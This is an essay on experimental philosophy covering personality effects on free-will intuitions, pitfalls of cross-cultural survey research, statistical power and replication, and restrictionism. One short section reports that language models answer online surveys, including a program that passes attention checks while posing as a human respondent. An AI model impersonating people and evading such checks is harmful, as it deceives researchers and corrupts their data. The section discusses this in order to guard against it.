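With 58 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.26 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size will either miss a weaker true correlation or exaggerate it.

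Feltz and Cokely (2019), in *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions*, combined 17 published and eight unpublished studies with 2,811 participants. The average correlation between extraversion and compatibilist answers was 0.19, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.15 to 0.24. Squaring the correlation shows that extraversion accounts for about 3.5 per cent of the variation in people's answers (the interval runs from about 2 to 5.5 per cent). If we pick two people at random, the more extraverted one will give the more compatibilist answer about 56 per cent of the time. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because short personality questionnaires are imprecise, which weakens correlations.

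The test for publication bias was not significant (p = 0.07), but this is only mildly reassuring because a test on 25 studies can easily miss bias. Including unpublished studies reduces the concern. Most of the evidence also comes from one group of researchers. Feltz and Cokely cite ten papers as replications, and one or both of them co-wrote eight. But two other teams have also found the link.

### Where the link weakens or disappears

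In the combined data, the correlation was 0.22 for emotionally charged acts such as murder and 0.09 for less emotional questions, including the one philosophers mostly debate, whether free will is compatible with determinism. The interval for the second correlation runs from −0.05 to 0.23, so there may be no link for the less emotional questions. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the difference between the correlations, which leaves some doubt about whether the link depends on how emotional the question is.

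Single experiments by Feltz, Cokely and their collaborators show how much the correlation can change.

| What participants judged | Participants (approximate) | Correlation between extraversion and saying that the person was free or responsible |
|---|---|---|
| A determined murder | 65 | 0.32 |
| Determined tax fraud | 62 | −0.06 |
| A determined murder, read on its own | 46 | 0.48 |
| The same murder, after three stories about manipulation | 40 | −0.17 |
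| Second experiment: the murder on its own | 90 | 0.20 |
| Second experiment: after three stories | 89 | 0.03 |
| Determined murder or tax fraud, in Spanish | 75 | 0.30 |
| The same acts, already written in a book of fate, in Spanish | 75 | 0.37 |

The first two rows suggest that extraverts react more strongly to a murder, not that they view determinism differently. Feltz and Cokely propose a similar explanation. Extraverts care more about getting on with others and control their emotions less tightly, so they may be quicker to hold someone responsible for a shocking act and give less weight to a possible excuse.

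The stories about manipulation come from an argument for incompatibilism by the philosopher Derk Pereboom. In the first, neuroscientists directly control a man's decision to kill a woman. In the second, they only program his genes, and in the third, his community trains him to make such decisions. In the last, his genes and an ordinary upbringing completely cause what he does. Pereboom argues that the man is not responsible in the first story and that no difference between the stories could make him responsible in the last. Most participants did not accept that conclusion. Average agreement that the man was free and responsible rose from 3.9 in the first story to 5.7 in the last.

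But among people who had read the whole series, emotional stability predicted answers to the last story and extraversion no longer did. The difference between the two extraversion correlations is unlikely to be due to chance in the first experiment, but it could easily be in the second. Philosophers usually think about determinism in the course of arguments like Pereboom's, so a link that appears when people read one story without the others may not be good evidence about philosophers.

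The last two rows raise a different problem. A scenario in which a book already contains John's decision, and makes it impossible for him to do otherwise, describes fate rather than determinism. In earlier English-language experiments, extraversion predicted answers about determinism but not about fate, suggesting a specific link with compatibilism. In the Spanish experiment it predicted both, so perhaps some extraverts say that people are free regardless of the scenario.

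### The philosophical personality argument

Feltz and Cokely drew a general conclusion from this research in 2012. Feltz and Cokely (2024), in *Diversity and Disagreement*, defend it at length. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Philosophers use intuitions as evidence for some of their claims.
2. Some differences in those intuitions go with differences in personality.
3. If so, whether a person accepts some of those claims depends partly on his or her personality.
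4. Therefore, whether people accept some philosophical claims depends partly on their personality.

Two further claims make the conclusion more worrying: that personality traits are stable and partly heritable, and that philosophical training does not remove their influence. If personality affected only beginners, or changed from week to week, more study or a second look might correct for it. If both claims are true, some long-running disputes between philosophers may partly reflect temperament.

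Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch, have challenged the idea behind the first premise. If philosophers accept a verdict about a case because of an argument for it, rather than because it strikes them as true, then differences in what strikes people as true matter less. Feltz and Cokely reply that they are only describing what many philosophers do, for instance with Gettier cases. This reply makes the first premise easier to accept but the third harder, because a philosopher who has arguments for her verdict may be less affected by her temperament.

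Kaija Mortensen and Jennifer Nagel objected to the second premise in 2016, on the grounds that the link between extraversion and judgements about free will had failed to replicate. The meta-analysis answers this fairly well, since a correlation of 0.19 will often fail to reach significance in a small study. Feltz and Cokely also report links between openness to experience and views about whether morality is objective, and between emotional stability and judgements about virtue. But the argument works only if personality predicts the intuitions that philosophers use as evidence. For free will, these include the general intuition that determinism does or does not rule out freedom, and the evidence linking personality to that intuition is weak.

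The third premise moves from a correlation to a claim about dependence. Extraversion might be correlated with something else that affects the answers, such as how people read the story. Even if extraversion influences an intuition, a philosopher may discard that intuition after weighing it against others, or hold a view for unrelated reasons.

Heritability adds little to the explanation. Genetic differences account for about half of the variation in traits like extraversion, so if extraversion accounts for 3.5 per cent of the variation in answers, its genetic part would account for less than 2 per cent. Feltz and Cokely suggest that heritable biases may help to explain why some philosophical debates have lasted for generations, but an influence this small could explain only a little of that persistence. Even if personality plays some part, it could leave nearly all of the disagreement unexplained.

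Feltz and Cokely mainly object to using intuitions to discover what freedom or knowledge is, as opposed to what people's concepts of them are. They do not think that personality differences undermine all of philosophy. In *Predicting philosophical disagreement* (2013), they warn that others have misused findings about individual differences, but they also call it irresponsible to ignore them.

### People who know the debate

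Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011), in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, tested what participants in Germany knew about the free will debate to see whether knowledge of philosophy removes the link. The test had ten true-or-false statements, such as that the trolley problem is about two trains on a collision course. Participants gained a point for each right answer, lost one for each wrong answer and got nothing for saying they did not know.

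People who scored higher on a test of knowledge about the free will debate gave more incompatibilist answers about a causally determined murder, and their scores accounted for 9 per cent of the variation in answers. Warmth, a component of extraversion, accounted for about another 5 per cent, and its relationship to the answers was about as strong among people who knew more. Schulz and colleagues conclude that expertise does not eliminate the influence of personality. This would be a problem for the expertise defence, the claim that philosophers' judgements are better than those of untrained people.

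But the study included few experts. The average score was 1.5 out of 10, where guessing would give 0, and 44 philosophy graduate students who helped to validate the test had averaged 2.9. The average and spread of the scores imply that at most about one participant in eight scored 5 or more. With so few knowledgeable participants, the study could easily have missed a weaker link among them. The test also measured whether people recognised names and terms, not how well they judged cases.

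David Yaden and Derek Anderson took the more direct approach of surveying professional philosophers, and found little connection between their personality traits and their philosophical views. This counts against the idea that temperament explains much of the disagreement in the profession. Temperament could still influence philosophers' first reactions to cases, since their considered views may depend on many other things.

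### Does reflection favour the right answer?

High scorers on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles, were more likely to deny knowledge in a Gettier case. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Stich and Machery also list a study of 870 people by Ángel Pinillos and colleagues that connected scores on this test with the side-effect effect.

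Extraverts are presumably no better than introverts at working out whether determinism rules out freedom, so a link between extraversion and people's answers looks like a bias. A link with reflectiveness might instead be evidence for the answer reflective people tend to give, because they are good at catching their own mistakes.

This argument is stronger for some cases than others. In the Gettier story about the hospital, a hasty reader could easily miss that Paul is right only by luck. Most low scorers also denied that Paul knew, so reflectiveness changed the size of the majority but not its answer. In this case, the link with reflectiveness modestly supports the usual verdict that Paul did not know.

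However, we can check the price of the ball with arithmetic, and we have no similar way to check whether Paul knows. Researchers could get better evidence by encouraging some participants to think again and seeing whether they change their answers. If they switched to the answer that high scorers prefer, and could point to a detail they had missed, it would be reasonable to call their first answer a slip.

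The Germans who knew more about the free will debate were more incompatibilist, which might mean that learning about the debate brings people closer to the truth. But Robert Kane, himself an incompatibilist, wrote in 1996 that compatibilism had surely become the dominant view among philosophers. If he was right, the people who knew most about the subject tended to be compatibilists. Incompatibilists may also find free will more troubling and so read more about it.

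### Empathy and psychopathic traits

In sacrificial dilemmas, where one person's death would save several others, a verdict may look worse because of the traits associated with it. People with more psychopathic traits, such as callousness and a lack of remorse, tend to be more willing to accept the sacrifice. Stich and Machery list several studies of personality and moral judgement, including one by Yu Gao and Simone Tang on psychopathic traits and utilitarian judgements in 302 college students. Côté and colleagues found that prompting people to feel empathy weakened the association between social class and judgements about these dilemmas.

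Guy Kahane and colleagues concluded in 2015 that accepting the sacrifice does not show an impartial concern for the greater good. Under the model that Friesdorf and colleagues used to compare men and women, one person can accept more sacrifices than another while caring much less about saving lives. Suppose one person decides by outcomes half of the time and otherwise rejects harm 80 per cent of the time. She rejects the sacrifice in 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent, of ordinary dilemmas. Another person decides by outcomes only 10 per cent of the time and otherwise rejects harm 30 per cent of the time. He rejects the sacrifice in 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 per cent, of them.

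Because the utilitarian answer is linked with psychopathic traits, we can't assume that people who give it have utilitarian reasons. A callous person may accept the sacrifice because the victim's death doesn't bother him, while a conscientious utilitarian accepts it with great reluctance. The case for saving five people is equally good or bad either way, so the link doesn't make the answer wrong. It mainly weakens the argument that utilitarianism is supported by the number of people who accept the sacrifice.

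### Personal differences without cultural ones

Knobe accepts that personality is related to people's intuitions but denies that intuitions differ dramatically between demographic groups. Both claims can be true, for example if extraverts and introverts disagree in the same way in every country and make up similar proportions of each population.

People in East Asia are somewhat less extraverted on average, but culture accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in extraversion. If extraversion accounts for 3.5 per cent of the variation in answers, cultural differences in extraversion would explain about 0.1 per cent of it. Lower extraversion would also make East Asians slightly less inclined to hold Bill responsible, but participants in Asia blamed him more than Europeans did, so extraversion probably did not cause that difference.

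Knobe suggests that people everywhere may find the problem of free will deeply confusing, perhaps because each person feels conflicting pulls. One experiment gives some reason to doubt this. When Nichols and Knobe asked separate groups about the rapist and the tax cheat in Universe A, 64 per cent said that the rapist could be fully responsible and 23 per cent said so of the tax cheat. If the same people had answered both questions in those proportions, at least 41 per cent would have given different answers. Yet when Feltz, Cokely and Thomas Nadelhoffer gave both stories to the same people, only 8 per cent answered differently, and 67 per cent gave the incompatibilist answer both times. Most of these participants may have had a settled view, or they may have noticed that the stories were similar and made their answers match. Researchers could check the second explanation by leaving a few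 weeks between the stories.

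## How cross-cultural vignette studies go wrong

Some of the uncertainty about culture, class and personality comes from the way researchers run their surveys. *P-curving x-phi* (Stuart, Colaço and Machery, 2019) distinguishes conceptual critics of experimental philosophy, who think survey results would be irrelevant to philosophy even if the surveys were flawless, from empirical critics, who object to how researchers design and analyse the surveys or point to failed replications. Empirical problems are especially serious in cross-cultural comparisons, because a flaw that affects one group more than the other can look like a cultural difference.

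### Choosing the participants

In the Buick study, Weinberg and colleagues used ancestry as a proxy for culture. Their East Asian group could have included both a student who had just arrived from Seoul and one whose parents grew up in New Jersey. Mixing the two tends to hide cultural differences. Suppose 60 per cent of people raised in South Korea and 30 per cent of people raised in New Jersey would say that Bob really knows. If half of the students of Korean ancestry grew up in New Jersey and answer as their neighbours do, the group's figure will be 45 per cent, and the measured gap will be 15 points instead of 30. Comparing groups by ancestry can also produce a misleading gap if they differ in something else, such as family income.

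The obvious remedy is to recruit people in the countries being compared. Researchers can also ask where participants grew up, which language they speak at home and how strongly they hold the values that are supposed to explain the difference. If those values don't predict answers within either group, the cultural explanation looks doubtful.

Recruiting abroad helps less if everyone is a student, because students are a more unusual group in a country where few people go to university. Cova, Strickland and colleagues, in *Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, repeated 40 published studies. Of the 39 that used participants, 25 had used students, whereas 29 of the replications used workers on Mechanical Turk. Twenty of 24 findings from students or passers-by replicated with online participants, so many results carry over from one easily recruited group to another. But nearly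 all of the 40 studies were about how answers change when the story or its presentation changes, so they give little evidence on whether a difference between students in two countries would also appear between farmers or shopkeepers. Testing that requires samples that reflect each country's mix of ages and education.

### Answers written by AI

Language models may also have written some of the answers in recent online samples. The teams that worked with Cova collected their data before chatbots were widely available. In 2025 Simone Zhang and colleagues reported that about a third of their participants on Prolific, a website similar to Mechanical Turk, said they had used a language model to help with open-ended questions. The same year, the political scientist Sean Westwood described a program that completes whole surveys by itself. It passed nearly all the standard attention checks and kept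 its answers consistent with an invented background.

If the same model produces 20 per cent of the answers in each country, and its answers don't differ by country, a true gap of 30 points shrinks to 24. Unequal contamination can create a gap where there was none. Suppose half of the people in each country would answer that Bob knows, but a model that usually reproduces the textbook verdict gives that answer only 10 per cent of the time. If the model produces 10 per cent of the answers in one country and 40 per cent in the other, the measured rates will be 46 and 34 per cent.

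Comprehension questions are a poor defence against answers generated by language models, since a model can answer them better than a tired human. Researchers can block pasting and record how long people spend typing, but a program can imitate human typing. Interviewing people in person is slower and more expensive, but much safer.

### Translating the story

Researchers commonly check a translation with back-translation. One translator puts the story into the new language, another translates it back without seeing the original, and the researchers compare the two English versions. This catches plain mistakes but can miss differences in meaning. For example, the second translator would translate the Bengali verb *jáná* as "know", although *jáná* doesn't always distinguish knowledge from belief.

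The wording of a question can change people's answers even within one language. Machery, Grau and Pury (2020), in *Love and Power*, describe a survey in which Vilius Dranseika and Renatas Berniūnas gave 208 people in Lithuania a version of the Gödel story with two different questions about the name. On one question, 67 per cent gave the descriptivist answer, that the speaker is talking about the true discoverer, while 25 per cent of the same people did on the other. That 42-point difference is larger than the original gap between New Jersey and Hong Kong. If a researcher had unknowingly used one wording in Lithuania and the other in Poland, the result could have looked like a large cultural difference.

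It is therefore safer to ask the question in more than one way in every language. Researchers can also assign bilingual people at random to read the story in one language or the other. If the two groups answer differently, the language is probably the cause. Interviewing a few participants about how they understood the question can reveal problems before the main survey.

An accurate translation may still describe unfamiliar things. A reader who has never heard of a Pontiac has to assume the car is American, and someone who has never seen a railway has to imagine a trolley before judging the case. Researchers often replace such details, as when they changed the trolley to a falling tree for the Yali. But then the two groups read different stories, which could explain a difference in their answers. If possible, both groups should judge both versions. If Americans answer the tree story the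 same way they answer the trolley story, the tree is less likely to explain why the Yali answer differently.

### Misreadings and answer options

Participants can misread a familiar story too. In a study of the Gödel case, Machery and colleagues asked whether John could describe the theorem's content, which the story had just said he could do. They also told people to copy a particular sentence into a box. Of the 843 people who finished the survey, 105 failed these checks.

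Unless a study checks that participants have read carefully, careless reading can look like a cultural difference. Suppose 20 per cent of careful readers in both countries would say yes to a question, but 30 per cent of the participants in one country misunderstand it and choose at random between yes and no. In that country, 29 per cent of participants will say yes instead of 20 per cent.

A comprehension check may exclude many more people in one country than in another, and those who remain may no longer be comparable. Researchers should therefore report results with and without the excluded participants. The check also has to test understanding, because participants can recognise a sentence about determinism, for example, without knowing what follows from it.

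A forced choice between "really knows" and "only believes" can also make two countries look different when they differ only in how people guess. Suppose that in both countries 20 per cent of people are sure that Bob knows, 40 per cent are sure that he doesn't, and 40 per cent have no idea. If the undecided people split evenly in one country but three quarters of them choose "really knows" in the other, the totals for "really knows" will be 40 and 50 per cent. An "I can't tell" option or a question about confidence would help identify the people who are guessing.

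Numbered scales let people express doubt, but people use them differently. Some tend to agree with any statement, and others avoid the ends of the scale. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, Chinese participants often chose the midpoint. They may have been undecided or more used to giving moderate answers.

Wording half of the statements positively and half negatively tends to cancel out a habit of agreeing. Researchers can also include a case that everyone is likely to condemn, such as a man who beats a child for fun, and see how close each group's ratings come to the end of the scale.

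### When equal averages mean different things

A question has measurement invariance if people who hold the same view tend to give the same answer whichever group they belong to. Suppose we could directly measure how wrong people think an act is, as a number *w* from 0 (not wrong at all) to 10 (as wrong as possible). People in country A use the whole range of a seven-point scale, and their average answer is 1 + 0.6*w*. People in country B avoid the ends of the scale, and their average answer is 2.5 + 0.3*w*.

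| How wrong people think the act is (*w*) | Average answer in A | Average answer in B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

Suppose people in country B give answers closer to the middle of a 7-point scale than people in country A who hold the same view. If the average answer is 4.6 in both countries, a researcher will report that they agree, even though people in B actually think the act is worse, at 7 out of 10 in wrongness rather than 6. If people in both countries think an act is very wrong, at 9 out of 10, the researcher will report a difference of 1.2 points that comes only from how they use the scale.

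Comparing how answers change between stories solves only part of the problem. If people in B only added a point to every answer, the change between two stories would be accurate, although the averages would be misleading. But here they also give answers that are closer together. If a change to the story moves everyone's view from 5 to 9, the average answer rises by 2.4 points in A and 1.2 in B, so the change seems to matter half as much in B. Therefore, when a study reports that an effect has the same direction everywhere but is weaker in some places, the direction is easier to trust than the difference in strength.

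Researchers test for invariance by asking several questions about the same thing and checking whether the answers are related to one another in the same way in each group. Many vignette studies ask only one question about each story, so researchers can't run this test on them.

Yes-or-no questions can also fail, because groups may use the same word differently. *Conceptual Differences*, a blog post about the 2001 results, uses the example of Martians who learn English and take "knowledge" to mean justified true belief. Hardly anyone would notice the difference in ordinary conversation. The Martians would call Gettier cases knowledge, but they would be using the word for something else, not disagreeing with us about what knowledge is. The post points out that one shared difference in meaning can't explain the East Asian students' answers, because those students disagreed among themselves.

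### How many people a comparison needs

The smallest group in the 2001 study was the eight East Asian students who read about Dave and his feeling about the coin. None of them said that Dave knew. If a share *s* of all such students would say so, the chance that none of eight does is (1 − *s*)⁸, which is 2.5 per cent when *s* is 37 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for *s* therefore runs from 0 to 37 per cent. The question was meant to identify people who take "really knows" to mean "feels sure", but eight answers can't rule out that a third of the East Asian students did so.

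Of the 23 East Asian students who read about the Buick, 57 per cent said that Bob knows, with a 95 per cent interval from about 37 to 74 per cent. The study provided good evidence of a gap between the groups, but the famous reversal was uncertain even before anyone tried to repeat it, because the true share among East Asian students at Rutgers could have been below half.

To see how many people a study needs, take the pooled figures for what a name refers to, 56 and 45 per cent. With the usual significance threshold and 80 per cent power, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

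*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

where *p* and *q* are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power. With *p* = 0.56 and *q* = 0.45, this gives 7.84 × 0.494 / 0.0121, or about 320 people per group. Detecting a gap half as large would take about four times as many.

The Buick study had 66 people in one group and 23 in the other. A study with groups of that size would have about a 15 per cent chance of detecting this gap. The gap in the sample would have to reach about 24 points to be statistically significant, so any significant result in the right direction would be at least twice the true gap.

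Small samples can also make a difference in degree look like a difference in what most people in each group think. Suppose 45 per cent of East Asian students and 30 per cent of Western students would say that Bob knows, so most people in both groups would deny it. In about 31 per cent of studies with the same group sizes, most of the East Asian sample would say that he knows. The gap between the groups would be statistically significant in more than half of those studies, and the researchers would report a reversal that doesn't exist.

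False failures to replicate arise in much the same way. Suppose a team trusts the original Buick percentages and wants a 95 per cent chance of detecting the gap. With 1.64 in place of 0.84, the formula gives a sample of about 60 people per group. If the true figures are 56 and 45 per cent, the team has only about a 23 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. *Replication controversies* (2014), a post on a statistics blog, calls it "no big deal" when someone fails to replicate a low-power study, because patterns in noisy samples often don't match the population.

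### A failure that may have been false

Machery and colleagues argue that this happened to a study of love and names. In 2014 Christopher Grau and Cynthia Pury asked 162 people to imagine that an exact copy had replaced someone they loved, and to rate how appropriate it would be to have the same feelings for the copy. People who thought the name "Gödel" referred to the thief rated this about 0.4 standard deviations less appropriate than people who thought the name referred to the true discoverer. Perhaps some people think that both love and names attach to a particular individual, whatever that individual is like.

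Dranseika and Berniūnas repeated the study in Lithuania with 387 people, a sample chosen to give them a 95 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the original. They found a gap of 0.2 standard deviations in the same direction, with a p-value of 0.092, and reported a failure to replicate. But if the true gap is 0.2, their study had only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting it. Machery and colleagues then surveyed 715 people in the United States and found a gap of 0.20, with a p-value of 0.01. Combining these two studies with the original gives a gap of 0.23.

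The Lithuanian result was therefore weak evidence against the original finding. The new study is good but not decisive evidence that the link exists. Machery and colleagues had planned for 80 per cent power to detect a gap of 0.2, but because of how the participants divided on the Gödel question, the study had about 72 per cent. They also hadn't registered their sample size or exclusion rules in advance. If the link is real, it is probably not much more than half as strong as Grau and Pury first reported.

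Machery and colleagues also warn against simply counting successes and failures. They describe 21 small studies of whether a one-question test predicts how well people do their jobs. Only 8 found a significant correlation, but all 21 correlations were positive, and together they show a real link.

One recommendation is to plan a replication around the smallest effect that would matter to the theory. Alternatively, researchers can plan for 90 per cent power to detect three quarters of the original effect and, if the result is not significant, run a larger study based on the combined estimate so far.

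### Countries that share a history

Surveying more people in each country does little to explain why countries differ. Researchers usually look for a correlation across countries, for instance between wealth and answers, and treat each country as a separate data point. But the Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America inherited their language, their main church and much of their law from the same empire. If people in ten of these countries give similar answers, the similarity may have one historical cause rather than ten independent ones. Participants in all ten may also have read the same Spanish translation, so an odd phrase would affect every result.

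Suppose *N* countries fall into groups of *m*, and the correlation between countries in the same group is *r*. By a standard formula, they provide about as much information about an average as *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent countries. With 42 countries in groups of six and a correlation of 0.5, that is 42 / 3.5, or 12. An interval calculated as if all 42 were independent would be only about half as wide as it should be.

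One remedy is to look for the correlation among countries within a single region, which share more of their history. Another is to check whether it appears separately in several regions that have had little contact with one another.

### Forty studies repeated

Cova and colleagues wanted to know how often findings in experimental philosophy replicate. An online list of 99 direct replications included 42 failures. But researchers are more likely to repeat findings they doubt, and 41 of the 99 replications concerned culture or gender, far more than the share of such studies in the field.

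Cova and colleagues chose studies from a list of 242 papers published between 2003 and 2015. From each year they took the most cited paper and two others at random, replacing a few studies that were hard to repeat. Twenty teams in eight countries ran 40 replications. The teams planned for 95 per cent power to detect the original effects and registered their plans in advance.

The teams judged that 31 of the 40 studies (about 78 per cent) had replicated. Of the 37 studies that had originally reported a significant effect, 29 showed one in the same direction when repeated. Under a stricter test that compared the size of the new effect with the original, 24 of 34 studies (71 per cent) replicated. A similar project in psychology had a success rate of between 36 and 47 per cent, depending on the measure.

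The original p-values are also reassuring. Significant p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 if there is no real effect, and mostly close to 0 if there is one. Cova and colleagues found few between 0.025 and 0.05.

Results differed greatly by type of study. Effect sizes in the next table are correlations. The remaining study used internet text instead of participants.

| What the study varied | Studies | Replicated | Average original effect | Average effect in replication |
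|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the story or task | 31 | 90% | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| How researchers presented it | 4 | 25% | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Who answered | 4 | 25% | 0.29 | 0.12 |

The content studies may have succeeded partly because people can, to some extent, predict these effects from their own reactions. Cova and colleagues cite research in which philosophers correctly predicted some of the field's main results. People's own reactions are much less useful for predicting how people in another country will answer.

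The low replication rate for studies of differences between respondents rests on very little evidence. Only one of four replications succeeded, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 81 per cent. Only one of the four studies, the 2004 study of names in New Jersey and Hong Kong, compared cultures. Its replication is listed as a success in an appendix but described in the text as a failure, and the 25 per cent figure is correct only if it failed. The project had also selected Lam's study of Cantonese speakers, but no team had the resources to repeat it.

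A critic on Daily Nous' *Which X-Phi Studies Replicate?* makes the same point about the small number of studies, and adds that effect size confounds the comparison, because smaller effects are harder to detect. But the replication teams chose their sample sizes to suit each original effect, so a small effect should have had a larger sample. The objection is strongest if the original studies exaggerated differences between people more than they exaggerated the effects of story content, and the averages in the table suggest that they did.

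What counted as a failure also matters. One of the three studies that failed to replicate had reported that extraversion does not predict judgements about free will. The replication found that it does, so this failure is evidence for a difference between people. Another was the study of love and names, which later replicated in the United States. The third was the 2004 study of names, and most other attempts to repeat it have succeeded.

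Machery and colleagues conclude that demographic effects in experimental philosophy are robust. They have a good case for the cultural difference in judgements about the Gödel case and for the link between extraversion and compatibilist answers. But Cova and colleagues tested only one difference between cultures, so we can't infer from their project how often such differences replicate.

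## The argument that variation should restrict the use of intuitions

Some differences between groups, such as the one over Gödel cases, seem to be real. It is a further question whether they give philosophers a reason to change how they work. Restrictionism is the view that they do, because evidence of variation should limit the use of intuitions as philosophical evidence. The usual argument runs roughly as follows:

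1. People's verdicts on a case vary with the group they belong to.
2. Belonging to one group rather than another has no bearing on which verdict is true.
3. Nothing apart from the verdicts themselves shows which group is right.
4. Therefore, philosophers should not use those verdicts as evidence without further support.

In *Who's Afraid of Cognitive Diversity?*, Egler imagines a philosopher who supports her theory of knowledge with her verdict on a case. The philosopher then learns that people in other cultures tend to give the opposite verdict, which favours a rival theory. She replies that her verdict is self-evidently correct and that everyone in her culture agrees. This reply is poor because people in the other cultures could say the same. Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch would question the example, since they deny that philosophers rely on intuitions as evidence.

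### How the argument developed

Weinberg and colleagues gave a version of the argument in the 2001 paper that reported the Buick study. They were mainly concerned with norms, or claims about how people ought to form beliefs. They argued that any method that derives norms from intuitions, including reflective equilibrium, will produce significantly different norms from significantly different intuitions, however the method works. They therefore suggested asking who is included when a Western philosophy professor appeals to "our" intuitions.

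Weinberg and colleagues also discussed a reply that Philip Kitcher had suggested to them: the intuitions that matter are the ones people reach after long reflection and discussion, and those might converge. They answered that nobody had shown this, and that people who discussed the same examples in a different order might settle on different answers.

In an experiment that Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Weinberg published in 2008, participants were more willing to say that a Truetemp character knows the temperature if they had just read about someone who clearly lacks knowledge, and less willing if they had just read about someone who clearly has it. Participants gave quick survey answers, so the experiment does not show that order would still matter after long discussion. But it extended the argument from differences between people to differences within one person. In a passage that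 Egler quotes, Swain and colleagues say that a person's culture and social class should make no difference to whether a story describes a case of knowledge, and that sensitivity to irrelevant factors undermines the status of intuitions as evidence. The same reasoning applies to the order of the stories, which also has no bearing on whether a story describes knowledge.

In 2007, Alexander and Weinberg wrote that the experiments seem to point to "the unsuitability of intuitions to serve as evidence at all" (quoted in Nagel). This conclusion is much stronger than that of the argument set out in premises above, which only casts doubt on verdicts that vary.

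Machery tried to close that gap with three arguments in his 2017 book *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*. In one, which he calls Unreliability, he counts judgements about a case as reliable if a judgement picked at random is likely to be correct. He argues that most of the cases researchers have tested elicit unreliable judgements, because the answers change a lot with who is asked or with the order and wording of the cases. He thinks most untested cases are probably similar, so philosophers should suspend judgement about a case unless they know it to be an exception.

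Another argument, Dogmatism, concerns what people should do when they learn that others disagree with them. Machery thinks the groups in these studies are epistemic peers, meaning that they are equally well placed to judge a question. He thinks peers should suspend judgement if they have no clear way of settling their disagreement, and he extends this to untested cases on which peers would probably disagree.

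But people might only seem to disagree because they use a word such as "know" in different senses. Machery's third argument, Parochialism, covers this possibility. If the disagreement is verbal, philosophers may be right about what their own word refers to, but they need a reason to think that it deserves more attention than what other people's word refers to. Machery explains on The Brains Blog that Dogmatism and Parochialism form a dilemma, because the disagreement is either genuine or verbal, and he thinks both possibilities are a problem for the method of cases.

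### What is left of the evidence

The Buick reversal was the best-known evidence for the argument, and it has not replicated. Nagel (2012), in *Defending the Evidential Value of Epistemic Intuitions*, points out that only two of the 11 comparisons in the 2001 paper, both for the Buick story, produced opposite majorities. She argues that the question of why we should prefer our own group's intuitions has real force only when the majorities are opposite. If two groups agree by different margins, that no more discredits their judgements than a difference in eyesight between groups discredits vision.

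The comparison with eyesight works well if one group is simply more careless than the other. It works less well for accidental harm, where people on Yasawa seem to apply a different moral rule from people in Los Angeles rather than see the same thing less clearly.

The claim that verdicts vary between groups is well supported for some cases and not for others. A philosopher who uses the hospital story against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief can point out that large majorities nearly everywhere agreed with her when researchers asked the contrast question. Her case would be weaker if she argued from the judgment that it is wrong to push a man off a footbridge, or that someone who takes the wrong bag by mistake is innocent.

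Restrictionists also have a fallback argument that does not depend on any particular result. Weinberg and colleagues said from the start that they wanted to shift the burden of argument. Anyone who assumes that other people share her verdict is making an empirical assumption and needs evidence for it. The failed replications do not undermine this point, because philosophers did not know they were largely right about the Buick story until researchers checked.

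However, this supports a much weaker restriction. If nobody has tested a case, neither the philosopher who uses it nor the restrictionist has survey evidence about whether people agree on it. It makes sense to look at the results for similar cases instead. A philosopher with a new Gettier case can then be fairly confident of agreement if it resembles the hospital story, but less so if it resembles the cases in which most untrained people attribute knowledge.

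### How many people can be right

Suppose a question has one right answer, and 56 per cent of people give answer A while 44 per cent give answer B. Then 56 per cent are right if the answer is A and 44 per cent if it is B, so at most 56 per cent can be right. In general, if a share *p* of people give answer A and the rest give answer B, the share who are right can be no higher than the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*.

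This ceiling depends on the overall split in answers, not on how the answers are distributed between groups. If 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another group of the same size give answer A, half of all the answers are A, just as they would be if both groups divided 50 to 50. Half of the people are wrong in either case, although group membership explains a lot of the disagreement in the first case and none of it in the second.

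| Judgement | Yes | No | Highest possible share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the man off the footbridge is acceptable (average of 42 countries) | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| Bill acted freely in a deterministic universe | 47% | 53% | 53% |
| The speaker is talking about the thief in Gödel-type stories (Western participants) | 56% | 44% | 56% |
| Turning the trolley onto one person is acceptable (average of 42 countries) | 81% | 19% | 81% |
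| Martin, with the chip in his brain, acted freely | 82% | 18% | 82% |

This is why Knobe thinks that disagreement within a group may raise the same worry as differences between groups. If 44 per cent of Westerners reject a Western philosopher's verdict about Gödel, she has a problem even if people in Hong Kong answer the same way Westerners do.

A difference between groups can still add evidence about what caused the disagreement. In the population that splits 80 to 20, a person who gives answer A can see that she would probably have given answer B if she had grown up in the other group. That suggests her upbringing, rather than anything about the case, produced her verdict. When a group splits evenly, the cause of the disagreement is unknown and could be something that bears on the truth, such as how carefully each person read the story.

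According to Egler, Machery thinks that people divide roughly evenly over philosophical cases, so a judgement picked at random has about an even chance of being right. That fits the first three rows of the table, but not the last two rows or the contrast question about the hospital story.

Widespread agreement doesn't guarantee that most people are right. Nagel describes an experiment by the psychologist Asher Koriat in which people judged which of two lines was longer. For one pair, about 85 per cent chose the wrong line. People were also more confident in answers that more people gave, whether or not those answers were correct. A philosopher's feeling that a verdict is obvious may therefore be a good sign that others will share it without being good evidence that it is true.

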